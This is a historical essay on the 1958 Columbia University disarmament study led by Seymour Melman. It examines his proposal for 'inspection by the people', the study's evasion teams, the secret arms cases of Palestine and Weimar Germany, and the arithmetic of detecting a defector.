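# Inspection by the People and Non-Physical Inspection in the 1958 Columbia University Disarmament Studies

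## What was the 1958 Columbia study, and who wrote it?

In 1958 a group at Columbia University proposed that a disarmament treaty require every citizen to report secret production of weapons to an international inspectorate. The group's leader, Melman, called this "inspection by the people" in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). He meant it to catch what inspectors of factories and missiles would miss.

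Inspection for disarmament means checking that states keep their agreements to limit or abolish weapons. The inspectorate is the international body that would carry out the checks and receive reports. No body with the powers Melman wanted existed in 1958, and the closest was the new International Atomic Energy Agency. Cory (1959), in *International Inspection*, noted that its staff could apply safeguards only in countries that had contracts with it or had asked for its services.

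### The missile race and the quarrel over inspection

Melman's group started work in January 1957 and took the production of large missiles as its main subject. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile that August and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The United States was building long-range missiles too, and in April 1958 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that the Navy had fired missiles from under water. Melman thought that events since the group started work had justified its choice of subject.

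Disarmament talks had by then gone on for more than a decade and had repeatedly stalled over inspection. According to a document released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet side usually replied that it could accept no inspection before general and complete disarmament.

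In 1958 President Eisenhower tried to get around this by giving the question to technicians. Time magazine reported that he had written to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to propose a joint study of how to inspect a halt in nuclear tests or in nuclear weapons production. His science advisers had just told him that international inspection was feasible, though not foolproof. Such assessments could quickly become outdated. Experts meeting in Geneva that summer planned a network to detect nuclear explosions above 5 kilotons. Within a year, Cory noted in a footnote, new data on underground explosions had led an American panel to conclude that the network would work only above 20 kilotons.

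### The project

Melman was a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia. In the same year he wrote a study of patents and research for a US Senate subcommittee. His later books include *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) and *The Permanent War Economy* (1974), both listed in Columbia University Libraries' *Seymour Melman papers*. The disarmament project belonged to Columbia's Institute of War and Peace Studies, according to Stein (1961) in *Henkin*, a review of the lawyer Louis Henkin's companion volume on what American law would allow. William T. R. Fox, the political scientist who directed the institute, wrote the foreword. He had been writing about the control of atomic weapons since the 1940s.

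Melman wrote the book's General Report, which draws the conclusions in about fifty pages. Eighteen papers by specialists support it. Most cover one technology each and the points at which it could be inspected: Jay Orear wrote on nuclear tests, D. G. Brennan on high-altitude missile tests, Vincent Groupé on biological warfare, and others on gyroscopes, air frames, engines and fuels. In two historical papers, Gershon Rivlin, a lieutenant colonel, described secret arms-making and smuggling, drawing mainly on the Jewish underground army in British-ruled Palestine, and E. J. Gumbel described Germany's hidden rearmament under the Weimar Republic. The sociologist William Evan contributed a six-country opinion poll on whether people would accept a duty to report.

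For the last layer of the study, Melman recruited three "evasion teams", gave them identical terms of reference and asked each to devise a plan for beating the inspection system. The teams worked separately and differed in their mix of occupations. One took on clandestine production, meaning the secret manufacture of weapons that the agreement forbids. Another planned what a country might hide before inspection began, and the third wrote from the position of a second-rank power. No soldiers or government officials took part, and Melman inferred that military professionals had probably thought of worse schemes.

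It is unclear who paid for the study, as Melman names no sponsor in the General Report. Money was evidently short, because in the appendix to his poll Evan blames "limited financial resources" for the number of countries, the small samples in four of them, and the few questions he could ask.

Melman also estimated the field staff needed at each kind of site in the United States alone, from 225 people at 15 stations listening for nuclear tests to between 5,000 and 10,000 at ordnance plants. His figures add up to roughly 15,000 to 31,000 people, not counting administrators or staff for the sampling checks he wanted in laboratories and metal-working plants. Because some people had told him that good staff would be impossible to find, he sent a questionnaire to Columbia's teachers of science, engineering and political science in March 1958. More than half replied, and of those, 68 percent said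 they would consider a two-year appointment and 16 percent a permanent one. This is weak evidence that he could recruit on the scale he needed, since respondents weren't committing to take a job and people who liked the idea were probably more likely to reply.

### What the study took for granted

Melman assumed a treaty banning the production of all major military equipment. Hardly anyone expected such a treaty soon, but he chose it because it posed the hardest problems, and an inspection method that worked for it should also work for a narrower agreement. At this stage he used "disarmament" for partial limits as well as total abolition. He later used the term more strictly. The Harvard Crimson's *Melman Attacks Defeatists Who Favor Arms Control* (1960) reported a speech in which he sharply distinguished disarmament from arms control, which he called a military plan, and blamed the popularity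 of arms control on "defeatists".

He also assumed that governments urgently wanted the treaty and would sign once they were satisfied it could be monitored. These assumptions keep the study technical, but they exclude much of what had held up the real negotiations. Stein, reviewing Henkin's book three years later, thought the important obstacles were nations' foreign policies, above all the Soviet Union's.

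Melman used the United States as the model territory because it had a large population and complex industry, and because Americans could best debate an inspection system if they first imagined it applied to themselves. Every other signatory would face the same inspection on the same terms. He acknowledged that a Soviet inspection would look different, since Soviet industry published no comparable data and had long trained people in secrecy, but he did not work through a Soviet case in the same detail.

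The contributors used only public information, even for guidance systems, where much of the relevant knowledge was classified. They inferred what they could from the job a device had to do. For example, a long-range missile needs extremely accurate gyroscopes, so somebody must own machine tools that can make them.

Melman believed that this restriction made his findings cautious, because fuller access would probably have shown inspectors more places to look. He conceded that it might also have revealed ways to bypass the places already chosen. He gave more weight to the first effect because an evader building a complex weapon must hide many activities at once, while an inspector needs to find only a few of them. This argument is good for missiles under construction, but much weaker for missiles hidden before the treaty takes effect or biological weapons that a small laboratory might make.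 Melman treated both as separate problems.

### What "workable" meant

Melman opened the General Report by stating that workable systems of inspection could be designed "to ensure compliance" with disarmament agreements. He then defined a workable system more modestly, as one that makes evasion "extremely difficult" and gives substantial assurance that any attempt would fail. Such a system cannot guarantee perfect compliance, and Melman thought that demanding a guarantee was a mistake, since nothing in nature or society offers one.

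To say how difficult evasion would be, he needed a particular evasion in mind. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any one of the world's larger land areas, allowing for about half of them to fail or be shot down. The rest is arithmetic:

- An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, leaving out research, factories and the warhead.
- At $5 for an hour of labour, overheads included, that comes to 400,000 hours of work.
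- A working year has about 2,000 hours, so each missile takes 200 man-years.
- The whole force therefore takes between 40,000 and 80,000 man-years.

Melman thought that a conspiracy would have to finish in about two years to be of any strategic use. He estimated that this would take the equivalent of 20,000 to 40,000 full-time workers, though he allowed for considerable error. The figure includes the labour that goes into raw materials and electric power, so many of those workers would be miners and steelworkers with no reason to suspect anything. Even so, building such a force would require a large industrial effort.

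In the General Report, however, Melman did not specify what chance of detection would be enough, or how few hidden missiles would be too few to matter. Elsewhere he wrote that the highest aim of inspection was to make evasion "virtually impossible", but in his summary he called systems workable in the sense that they were major deterrents. These standards differ, because a one-in-three chance of exposure might deter a government from evasion but still be too low for its rival to accept.

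Melman's conclusion rested on his judgment that relaxing the arms race would improve human security enough to justify some risk of successful cheating. Someone who thought the arms race less dangerous than he did, or a hidden missile force more dangerous, could accept every technical paper in the book and still reject its main finding.

His verdict also had conditions. The inspectorate had to be able to follow up suspicious evidence, which in practice meant unrestricted access to places and people. It also had to combine methods, because each had different weaknesses. A suspicious aerial photograph was of little use unless somebody could then visit the site.

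### Two proposals and their authors

All of this depends on the distinction between physical and non-physical inspection. Physical inspection examines weapons, factories, materials, tests and records. Non-physical inspection seeks out what people know about violations, either by inviting them to report or by questioning them. For example, to find out whether a workshop is making parts for missile guidance, a physical inspector measures the precision of its machine tools, while a non-physical inspector hopes to hear from the machinist. Melman also wanted inspectors to sample the alumni lists of technical schools and find out where graduates in critical fields were working. This report counts that as physical inspection because the evidence comes from a record and the graduates don't have to tell anyone anything.

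Inspection by the people, the voluntary kind, was Melman's own idea. At several points in the General Report he passed on suggestions from people he did not name, but he introduced this one with "The writer suggests". Evan, who built his poll around the idea, also credited it to Melman.

The other kind came from Lewis Bohn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In a 1956 memorandum, written before the Columbia project began, Bohn proposed that inspectors question the people who would know of any violation. He later named the idea "knowledge detection" and envisaged using lie detection to help. In Bohn's scheme an inspector chooses an official or a scientist to question, whereas in Melman's a citizen decides to approach the inspectorate.

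Bohn explained the idea more fully, under yet another name, in the 36-page RAND paper *Psychological inspection* (1960). It describes a search for violations "in people, not in places" and offers this as a supplement to physical inspection, which is also how Melman saw his own scheme. RAND staff usually wrote papers in this series on their own time, as individual scholars, so this one should not be read as RAND policy. A chapter called "Non-Physical Inspection Techniques" followed in 1961.

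Later writers conflated Melman's and Bohn's ideas. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, wrote that Melman and "Louis" Bohn had been working independently, then described their shared idea as having people report violations to an international authority. This description fits Melman better than Bohn. But Portnoy cited Bohn's 1961 chapter for a legal penalty on failing to report and for telephone offices where informants could call anonymously, so by then Bohn had taken up voluntary reporting as well. Portnoy offered no evidence that the two worked independently, but nothing in Melman's text contradicts him. The General Report and Evan's paper never mention Bohn, and Melman's long footnote listing earlier work on disarmament omits him.

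Some later citations mistakenly place Bohn's 1956 memorandum in the 1958 book. The contents list in Melman's volume gives an author for the foreword, the preface, the General Report and each of the eighteen papers, and Bohn is not among them. The three evasion-team reports have no names beside them in the list, but they cover schemes for cheating rather than methods of questioning. The confusion may have arisen because Brennan wrote the missile-test paper for Melman and then edited the 1961 collection that included Bohn's chapter.

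A second misattribution dates from 1959, when Cory cited page 39 of *Inspection for Disarmament* for the suggestion that an international agency should offer rewards to citizens who informed on treaty violations. Page 39 contains the duty to report and the start of Melman's plan for reaching the public through radio, television and newspapers. On the next page, Melman promises informants protection and help in moving to another country, but he does not offer them money anywhere in the General Report. The best-known offer of rewards together with asylum is in the physicist Leo Szilard's *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), which Portnoy cited for both.

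## Why was inspecting factories and weapons not enough?

Melman brought citizens into inspection because his technical contributors had left gaps in the system. They were fairly sure that an inspectorate could detect weapons tests and monitor large factories, but they did not know how it would find weapons that already existed. In the General Report, he goes through their papers one technology at a time, looking for a material, machine or skill that an arms maker needs and an inspector can monitor.

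### Tests and large factories

Nuclear tests were the easiest violation to detect. Orear concluded that no country could secretly test a nuclear bomb if monitoring stations stood within 300 miles of the blast and the bomb was appreciably larger than the "blockbusters" of the Second World War. The stations would detect sound waves in the air, tremors in the ground and the flash, and would sample the air for radioactivity. An underground explosion gives no visible flash, but Orear thought that instruments could tell its tremors from those of an earthquake. Melman accepted these conclusions with few reservations. Orear was probably too optimistic, since a blockbuster held only a few tons of explosive and the Geneva experts planned their network for explosions above 5 kilotons.

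For missile tests, Brennan proposed a worldwide network of radar stations. These could stand farther apart than Orear's stations, so the two networks could share sites. Melman thought that together they would make secret launches of long-range rockets virtually impossible. Melman recommended both kinds of monitoring for the first agreements, partly because the instruments would work without anybody entering a factory. But test monitoring mostly detects weapons that are still being developed. A country with a proven missile can make more of them, and Burlage, who wrote on engines, warned that inspecting development work would not help against that.

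The size of weapons and the plants that made them also helped inspectors. An army needs thousands of tanks and heavy guns, few plants can build the engines, and ships need a seaboard. The Army's Redstone missile was 63 feet long, a new missile plant outside San Diego had cost $40 million, and a plant for separating uranium for bombs cost about $1 billion. Melman reasoned that such plants would be hard to duplicate in secret, and almost impossible if inspectors also watched the firms that made the critical machinery. His best example among missile parts was the gyroscope. Avallone found that some gyroscope components had to be accurate to millionths of an inch, which took machine tools that only a few factories owned. Even this check might not last, because airliners could one day need equally precise gyroscopes, and more factories would then own the tools.

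Most other parts of a missile were less useful to inspectors. The specialists found little to single out in the electronics, solid-fuel engines and common fuels, because these relied on components or chemicals in ordinary trade. Boley, writing on air frames, thought that no single item would expose an illegal programme and that inspectors would have to build a case from many small discoveries. Melman wanted to combine methods for the same reason. This makes sense for a missile under construction, which leaves traces in many places, but a finished missile underground leaves far fewer.

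### Concealed missiles and old stockpiles

Levison reported that aerial cameras could pick out objects a foot across, but he compared finding an underground launching site to finding manhole covers from 50,000 feet. He expected aerial inspection to be of "almost no value" once countries had intercontinental missiles. Melman's conclusion was slightly milder: photographs could help locate the factories but would not reveal missiles already made and carefully hidden.

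Secret military spending was no easier to detect. Burkhead estimated that American officials could easily hide the purpose of up to $100 million in the federal budget, and larger sums with increasing difficulty. The missile force Melman had in mind would cost $400 million to $800 million over two years. He thought a government could hide this in a budget system "comparable to that of the United Nations", which must be a slip for the United States, since the UN's entire budget was far smaller. But he also cited a League of Nations commission that decided in 1933 that standard accounts and close supervision could give substantial control over military spending.

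The commission's method depended on spending that appeared in the accounts, and Germany had already kept large sums out of its own. CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* describes "black" funds that the German navy reserved for clandestine purposes in the 1920s. The funds began with at least $25 million from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered the navy to scrap.

Groupé pointed out that research on biological weapons uses much the same staff and equipment as medical research, and that a laboratory could pass a sampling test and still be doing weapons work. Bulk production and field trials would be easier to notice. Even so, Melman thought that a small country might manage to make some kind of "poor man's atom bomb", and that people had paid biological weapons too little attention.

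Hidden stockpiles worried Melman most. Once a treaty took effect and a government declared how many warheads it had, inspectors would need to find out whether there were others. Melman would not rely on records for this, because they could be forged. Forgery would be laborious, since armies give expensive equipment serial numbers and document every transfer, and the forger would have to keep all those papers consistent.

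Derman and Klein tried a statistical approach. Inspectors would watch a factory for a while, measuring its output along with things it used, such as electricity and water. They would then fit an equation, which in its simplest form is:

output = a + b₁ × electricity + b₂ × water

Here *a*, *b₁* and *b₂* are numbers estimated from the period of observation. Inspectors can put old meter readings into the same equation to estimate what the factory made in earlier years, then compare the estimate with the government's declaration. The two men tried the method at a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They found that the error could well be larger than a disarmament inspector could tolerate. One reason was that the plant had become steadily more productive, so an equation fitted to current production did not hold for earlier years.

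Operators of chemical plants that processed uranium for weapons could measure what went in and came out only to within a few percent. If a country had made enough material for 5,000 warheads (an invented figure), a 2 percent error could hide enough for 100. Melman concluded that the problem "remains substantially unsolved". He suggested that early agreements might have to control new production while letting governments keep some of their existing arms in registered stores.

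Inspectors have since had some success with past production. South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and declared them in 1993. A participant's account published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) describes checking the nuclear material as complicated but well within the abilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency's accountants. South Africa had few weapons, though, and it invited the inspectors to every site. The United Nations institute UNIDIR and its partners used a former Swiss air defence base to test ways to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons (*Menzingen Verification Experiment*, 2023). Such methods are useful when inspectors know which site to visit, but Melman was worried about sites that nobody had declared.

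### Would one defector be enough?

A secret missile programme could not do without a large workforce. Melman estimated that it would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years, which amounts to 20,000 to 40,000 people working for two years. A large missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, which workers had to make, test, assemble, pack and move.

The estimate leaves out research, new factories and warheads, so the full effort would be larger. But intermediate-range missiles cost about half as much, so a country whose targets were closer would need about half the labour. A conspiracy that could wait five years instead of two would need only 8,000 to 16,000 people at a time, although it would have to keep its secret for longer. Melman thought the sense of danger that led the conspirators to cheat would also make them hurry.

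From the size of the workforce he inferred that "defection by even one man from a clandestine effort would reveal its existence". He gave no estimate of how likely that defection was. The calculation below is this report's own illustration. If *n* people understand what they are working on, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it during the project, the chance that at least one of them reports is:

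1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that one person stays silent, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that everybody does.

| People who understand the project | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 87% |

The first row supports Melman's case. A workforce of 20,000 will probably produce an informant even if people are extremely reluctant to report. But many of the 20,000 would be miners or steelworkers with nothing to report. If only 200 people understand the purpose of the work, each of them has to be about a hundred times more willing to talk for the risk of exposure to be the same.

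Melman knew that workers might not know what they were making. He observed that American firms often had people make parts without telling them what the parts were for, and that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had done this on a large scale. He never estimated how many workers in a secret missile programme would know enough to be useful. His reporting scheme was meant partly to raise that number by having the inspectorate tell the public which signs to look for.

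A report must also reach the inspectorate, convince it and lead it to the right place. If 20,000 workers know of a violation and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 86 percent when every report succeeds, but 18 percent when only one in ten does.

The assumption of independence is probably the weakest part of the calculation. People who work together share an employer, often a town and sometimes a cause, and whoever hires them for secret work can choose the ones least likely to talk. *The Times* of London reported an example in a story that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *Germany and Disarmament* (1922). Allied inspectors searching for hidden arms after the First World War eventually found at least 100 howitzer tubes in a factory at Heidenau, near Dresden. The workmen had known about them all along and had backed the management when it obstructed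 the search, so it would have been a mistake to count each man as a separate chance of exposure.

Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the workforce is so united that nobody will ever report, and that otherwise each of the 20,000 workers has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting. The average willingness to report is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of exposure falls from 86 percent to about 49 percent. Hiring more people of the same kind could never raise it above 50 percent, because in half the cases they all stay silent.

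### Jewish arms production in Palestine

Melman had two historical cases in which large groups made illegal arms under inspection. The one that troubled him more was British-ruled Palestine, where the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, made small arms, grenades and mortars and smuggled in heavier weapons. Its workshops each employed from a handful of people to more than a hundred. He considered the British army, police and civil service a capable inspectorate, and they had powers that no treaty was likely to grant. They could search roads and ports, or impose a curfew and search house to house.

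Even so, they found no more than 1 percent of the illegal arms. The underground's leaders also knew of no proven case of a British agent infiltrating their organisation. Melman attributed this to "virtually impenetrable social solidarity", against which technical inspection was of little use.

Both findings come mainly from the underground's side. Melman checked Rivlin's account on the spot by talking to former operators of the secret workshops, but they had every reason to remember their work as a success. He acknowledged that there may have been an agent the leaders did not know about. Still, there is other evidence that people kept quiet. Vining, writing for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, says that one underground ammunition factory became publicly known only in 1987, almost forty years after British rule ended, when a teacher read a worker's diary.

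This silence does not quite refute the one-defector argument. If 1,000 people knew about the workshops and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of informing, the chance that none of them would inform is about 90 percent. The record in Palestine is therefore compatible with different views about what 20,000 missile workers would do. The Haganah was also making mortars rather than intercontinental missiles, and informing would have meant helping an occupying power find them, which people would be especially reluctant to do.

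The Irgun, another underground group in Palestine, had a harder time keeping its weapons. It lost a great many during the "Season", the rival Haganah's campaign against it in the mid-1940s. An Irgun veteran whose memoir appears on the Israeli website Daat recalled that the Haganah emptied all of the group's arsenals in Haifa and found its main store in Petah Tikva, with three tons of explosives, revolvers and ammunition. It presumably helped that the Haganah's men came from the same community as the people they were searching. This supports Melman's belief that people with local knowledge can find what outsiders miss, though here an armed organisation was using that knowledge against a rival.

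### Weimar Germany

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned a German air force, and an Allied commission checked compliance for much of the 1920s. The people who organised secret rearmament had less public sympathy than the Haganah. Melman described the population around them as "partly hostile", but a substantial part of it supported them, and many people regarded helping the inspectors as treachery. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, describes wide support for the secret preparations at the national and local levels, and officials who collaborated with the army in the name of national defence.

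The Allied inspectors apparently tried paying for information. HistClo's *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty* mentions cash bounties for leads to illegal stores, though it is an amateur history page with plenty of errors, and it draws on Gumbel's paper. It also says that the commission's legal status was never fully settled, which left its staff without adequate protection, and that some of them were assaulted. If so, the commission was asking informants to trust it when it could not reliably protect its own staff.

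Some Germans publicly disclosed what they knew. HistClo recounts that dock workers at Stettin became suspicious of three Soviet ships in October 1926, insisted on seeing the cargo and found about 350,000 grenades meant for the German army. Journalists published much more, and *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) examines the treason cases that followed. In the most famous case, Germany's supreme court sentenced Walter Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison after Kreiser wrote in the magazine *Die Weltbühne* in 1929 that the army was illegally building an air force and cooperating with the Soviet Red Army.

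Tscheu thinks that such sentences generally did not frighten others into silence. The supreme court convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, most of them against communists, and the convicted could keep publishing from prison. Berthold Jacob, convicted in 1928, had said beforehand that he and his supporters were "unconcerned" about possible proceedings. Meanwhile, government support for rearmament grew, as did a cross-party "defense consensus". In 1928 the Social Democrat lawyer Paul Levi said that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament.

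Weimar Germany is an awkward example for Melman because its secret rearmament was exposed repeatedly and still continued. He thought that public backing had protected the secret, and that more public support for reporting could have frustrated the effort. The Allies' inspectors had written that quantities of arms were hidden in Germany. According to *Germany's Obligations*, a 1933 Press Association wire story, their report had been secret since 1927 and came out only because a Belgian senator pressed for it. More informants would not have made much difference unless the Allies had been willing to act on what they learned. Melman did require an inspectorate that could follow up evidence, but such an inspectorate could not necessarily make a government stop rearming.

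### What the successful cases had in common

Melman found three conditions for successful clandestine production in these two histories. A core group believed in the cause and would accept personal risk for it. A substantial part of the population, including a government or something close to one, supported this group and shielded it from the inspectors. And the operators learned to make their work look ordinary to the inspectors.

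RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018), an unsigned extract that appears to be the opening of Gumbel's paper, gives a very similar list for Germany. It adds that the popular support came from Germans' resentment of military limits that applied only to them, and from the inflation that had made many of them poor.

Gumbel stressed the role of government, arguing that nobody could run illegal arms production on a large scale without the complicity of at least part of a government. In Germany the government organised much of the work. In Palestine the Jewish Agency, which included the directors of the underground army, acted as a "shadow government" to which the Jewish population gave its loyalty. Melman accepted Gumbel's view and added that an army which formed a "state within a state" would threaten disarmament from the start. However, "government" covers very different arrangements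 here. Tscheu notes that the German army's leaders sometimes acted with the cabinet's knowledge and sometimes without it.

Two cases cannot establish that these conditions are necessary, particularly since Melman set out to study successful clandestine production and had no failures for comparison. The Irgun's losses fit his view that a secret arms effort needs broad backing, but they are one more anecdote from the same small territory.

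He nevertheless thought that, where the three conditions held, an evader could get past checks on materials, machines and finished products "with substantial success". Tests of nuclear bombs and high-altitude missiles were the important exceptions. An inspectorate therefore needed information from the people doing the work.

A population that hides workshops from inspectors will probably not write to those inspectors either, so the second condition undermines both physical inspection and inspection by the people. Melman answered, relying on Evan's poll, that the public of 1958 would behave differently. He also acknowledged a case that no poll could settle, in which a government rules by terror and might force people to take part and keep quiet even if they hated what it was doing.

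### The evasion teams

Three evasion teams planned ways to beat the inspection system, which gave Melman another check on it. All three thought it would be extremely difficult to produce complex weapons in secret. Team B, which planned what a country might do before inspection began, thought hiding existing arms was most likely to succeed. Melman agreed, and accepted that a country might have hidden weapons fully in place while a treaty was still coming into force.

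The teams' judgment is hard to weigh because they only wrote plans, and nobody played the inspector against them or scored the results. They may have found secret production difficult partly because Melman had left the military officers who knew most about it off the teams. Their finding about existing stockpiles is more persuasive. It agrees with Levison's doubts about aerial photography and with the failed attempt to estimate past output, and even a team without professional experience found a plan that Melman took seriously.

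It also exposes a gap in the one-defector argument. The people who built the weapons did so openly and legally before the treaty. They can tell an inspector that the missiles once existed, which the government may already have admitted, but they may not know where any missing ones are now. Melman wrote that "many people" would be needed to create a secret store, but he gave no number, and his manpower estimate covers only manufacturing. If 200 people know the secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the risk that anyone reports it is 2 percent, as in the table above.

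Team B also thought that as few as six men could operate some of the weapons. Melman replied that six men could not fight a military campaign without the help of at least part of the population. His reply is fair if the aim is conquest, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about a single devastating strike, or about a government that keeps back a few missiles to threaten one.

### The evasion mentality

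Melman thought that evasion ultimately depended on what people believed. He called the danger an "evasion mentality," meaning that enough of a population believed breaking a disarmament agreement was justified. The people running an evasion operation would have an ideology that required it, and they would also think it natural, or even admirable, to design, make and use weapons of mass destruction. He considered this acceptance of the weapons critical. The "final line of defense" would be a society in which most people found such acts unthinkable.

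The term is useful, but Melman left it vague. He did not say how much of a population had to share the mentality, or how an inspectorate would recognise it before finding the weapons. He mentioned in a footnote someone's suggestion that an international agency could monitor political debate for signs that a government was encouraging the mentality, but he did not develop the idea.

Melman thought that an arms race makes people afraid, and that fear makes cheating seem reasonable. Even a limited agreement with reliable inspection should therefore calm people somewhat, making evasion less attractive and a wider agreement easier to inspect. For this reason he wanted to start early with partial measures such as a ban on nuclear tests, well before anyone had solved the problem of hidden stockpiles.

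The German case suggests that a disarmament agreement can also help to produce the mentality that defeats it. According to Tscheu, the consensus for rearmament grew because the other European states had not disarmed as the Treaty of Versailles led Germans to expect. Melman's treaty would have applied the same terms to every signatory, removing the most obvious grievance. But equal terms would not be enough if people came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other side was cheating.

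## What would citizens have been asked to do, and what were they promised?

Melman wanted to counter the evasion mentality by making it "an explicit obligation" for citizens to report violations. His plan takes up about six pages of the General Report. The inspectorate would tell citizens what to look for, receive their reports by ordinary post, and protect the people who sent them.

He hoped this would produce a "randomly distributed network" alongside the professional inspectors. A government that meant to cheat could find out where the inspectors worked, but it could not know in advance which of its own mechanics or clerks might write a letter. The inspectorate would have little control over the network, since it could not send volunteers to a factory it wanted checked.

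In his paper for Melman's book, Evan called the 1958 plan's duty to report violations a legal one and noted that nations would have to give up some sovereignty to create it. A worker who saw a violation and kept quiet would have broken this duty, but neither Evan nor Melman specified a penalty.

### What the inspectorate would tell the public

Governments would agree to give the inspectorate minimum amounts of radio and television time and newspaper space. Melman did not specify the amounts or who would schedule the broadcasts, so a reluctant government might have met its obligation by airing them when few people would be listening or watching. He also thought inspectors could take part in the work of local universities.

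The inspectorate would use its airtime partly to argue that the treaty was "mankind's shield against mutual extermination" and that any violation was therefore a crime against humanity. Melman thought that teaching this worldwide could make a government's position untenable if it were caught cheating. He passed on someone else's suggestion that success would probably depend on people in various countries becoming freer to speak their minds.

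The inspectorate would also describe the signs of secret arms production. Melman's examples include particular manufacturing processes and machines, parts with very fine tolerances, and parts that met the strength and temperature requirements of missile air frames. He wanted people to watch for military work in the workshops of schools and universities, for disguised research laboratories, and for certain kinds of accident.

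These are only categories, and the inspectorate would have had to write the actual list. A warning about "unusually precise" parts would be little help to a machinist unless it gave an exact tolerance he could compare with his drawings. But the government would hear the same broadcasts, and it would learn from an exact list which signs to hide or spread among several workshops.

### Letters and test letters

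Citizens needed a way to send reports that the government could not secretly block. Melman suggested the post, because the inspectorate could test it by having its staff constantly mail letters and packages from different parts of the country to its published address in the capital. If any went missing or arrived with signs of tampering, the inspectorate would know that somebody was working against it. Melman wanted to use the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives in designing the envelopes, presumably so that nobody could open and reseal one without leaving a trace.

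This test works well against a government that interferes with the mail at random. If censors take 1 letter in 100 and the inspectorate sends 500 test letters, the chance that at least one disappears is more than 99 percent, by the same arithmetic as for informants in a workforce. The inspectorate would have to allow for ordinary losses, which it could estimate by sending letters to other addresses.

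A careful government would target particular letters rather than intercept them at random. Suppose the police take only the letters from the postbox outside one secret factory, and 1 test letter in 10,000 passes through that box. Sending 1,000 test letters would then give only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the interception. The inspectorate could improve the odds by posting more letters near places it suspected, but it needed the public's help mainly with places it did not suspect.

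Portnoy, who compared several proposed channels in 1971, thought the post was sufficient and the alternatives intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. The post already existed, and a person writing a letter attracts less attention than one walking into an inspectors' office. But letters are slow, and the inspectorate cannot question an anonymous writer.

### The promise of protection

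Melman insisted that anyone who reported secret production must automatically have the inspectorate's protection, presumably without having to apply and wait for a decision. He was less definite about what the protection would consist of, writing that it "could very well include" help in moving between countries and temporary security for people where they lived. He did not mention an informant's family, lost wages or chances of finding work abroad.

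He also thought that legal systems outside the existing national ones might have to deal with violations. He was concerned with punishing violators, but informants would also have had an interest in this, because otherwise the courts of the government they had accused might decide whether a violation had taken place.

Melman left the design of these courts and punishments to the legal profession. Lawyers would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work and decide whether individual officials or whole governments would answer for violations. He saw a strong case for letting the international authority redefine what was forbidden, because a country might otherwise justify its work by citing a definition written for obsolete weapons. He also worried about officials who were merely uncooperative, but he offered no standard for judging them.

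His staffing estimates, which left out administrators, don't include anyone to read letters from the public or to interview and guard informants. Protecting a few hundred families would have taken people with quite different skills from the engineers he planned to recruit.

### Following one report

Two years after the treaty takes effect, a machinist in an American instrument factory might be grinding gyroscope parts to a finer tolerance than the factory's usual customers need, for a buyer the foreman will not name. If he heard the inspectorate mention that tolerance in a broadcast, he might wonder whether to write to them.

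He could be mistaken, since the parts may be for an airliner or a scientific rocket. Melman's inspectorate would ask for "any evidence" of a violation, so he should probably write even if he is unsure. The inspectorate can protect him and ask where the parts went next only if he signs the letter, but his signature would also identify him to anyone who opens it. The test letters might eventually reveal that the police were opening mail, but the police would have read his letter by then.

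If the staff judge that the letter is not a mistake or a hoax, inspectors can go straight to the factory, because Melman wanted them to have unrestricted access to places and people. They may find the parts and the drawings if they get there within days, but if they take weeks, the managers may have moved the work or prepared an innocent explanation.

The letter is useful even if the inspectors have already been to the factory, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Melman described an illegal arms workshop inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad the inspecting officers never thought of going in. He wanted inspectors from many countries partly because work that looks normal in one culture may look odd to people from another. A worker's letter would be a more direct way to get inspectors to search the right place.

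The visit also puts the machinist in danger. If six people grind those parts, the managers have only six suspects once an inspector walks up to the right machine. The inspectorate could disguise its interest by searching other departments too. It could also move the machinist to safety beforehand, but his disappearance would warn the managers. Melman did not discuss this choice.

If the inspectors find the parts, they can trace them to the next workshop and perhaps expose the whole project. If they find nothing, the machinist has still accused his employer, and perhaps his government, and he needs protection, which an automatic guarantee should provide. But if everyone who wrote to the inspectorate got help moving abroad, some people would write because they wanted to emigrate.

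### What American law would have allowed

Melman expected unrestricted access to raise legal problems over governmental, personal and property rights, and referred readers to the companion study, Henkin's *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958). That study examined the difficulties that arms control and inspection might raise under the U.S. Constitution and laws. Henkin returned to the constitutional questions in *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960).

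Henkin called his book "a memorandum of law" and assumed a more cautious policy than Melman's. In Henkin's outline, the United States would keep its full military strength while agreeing to small first steps, such as a halt to weapons tests. A country that keeps most of its weapons also keeps most of its lawful secrets, so a worker who reported a suspicious part might reveal something about a weapon the treaty allowed.

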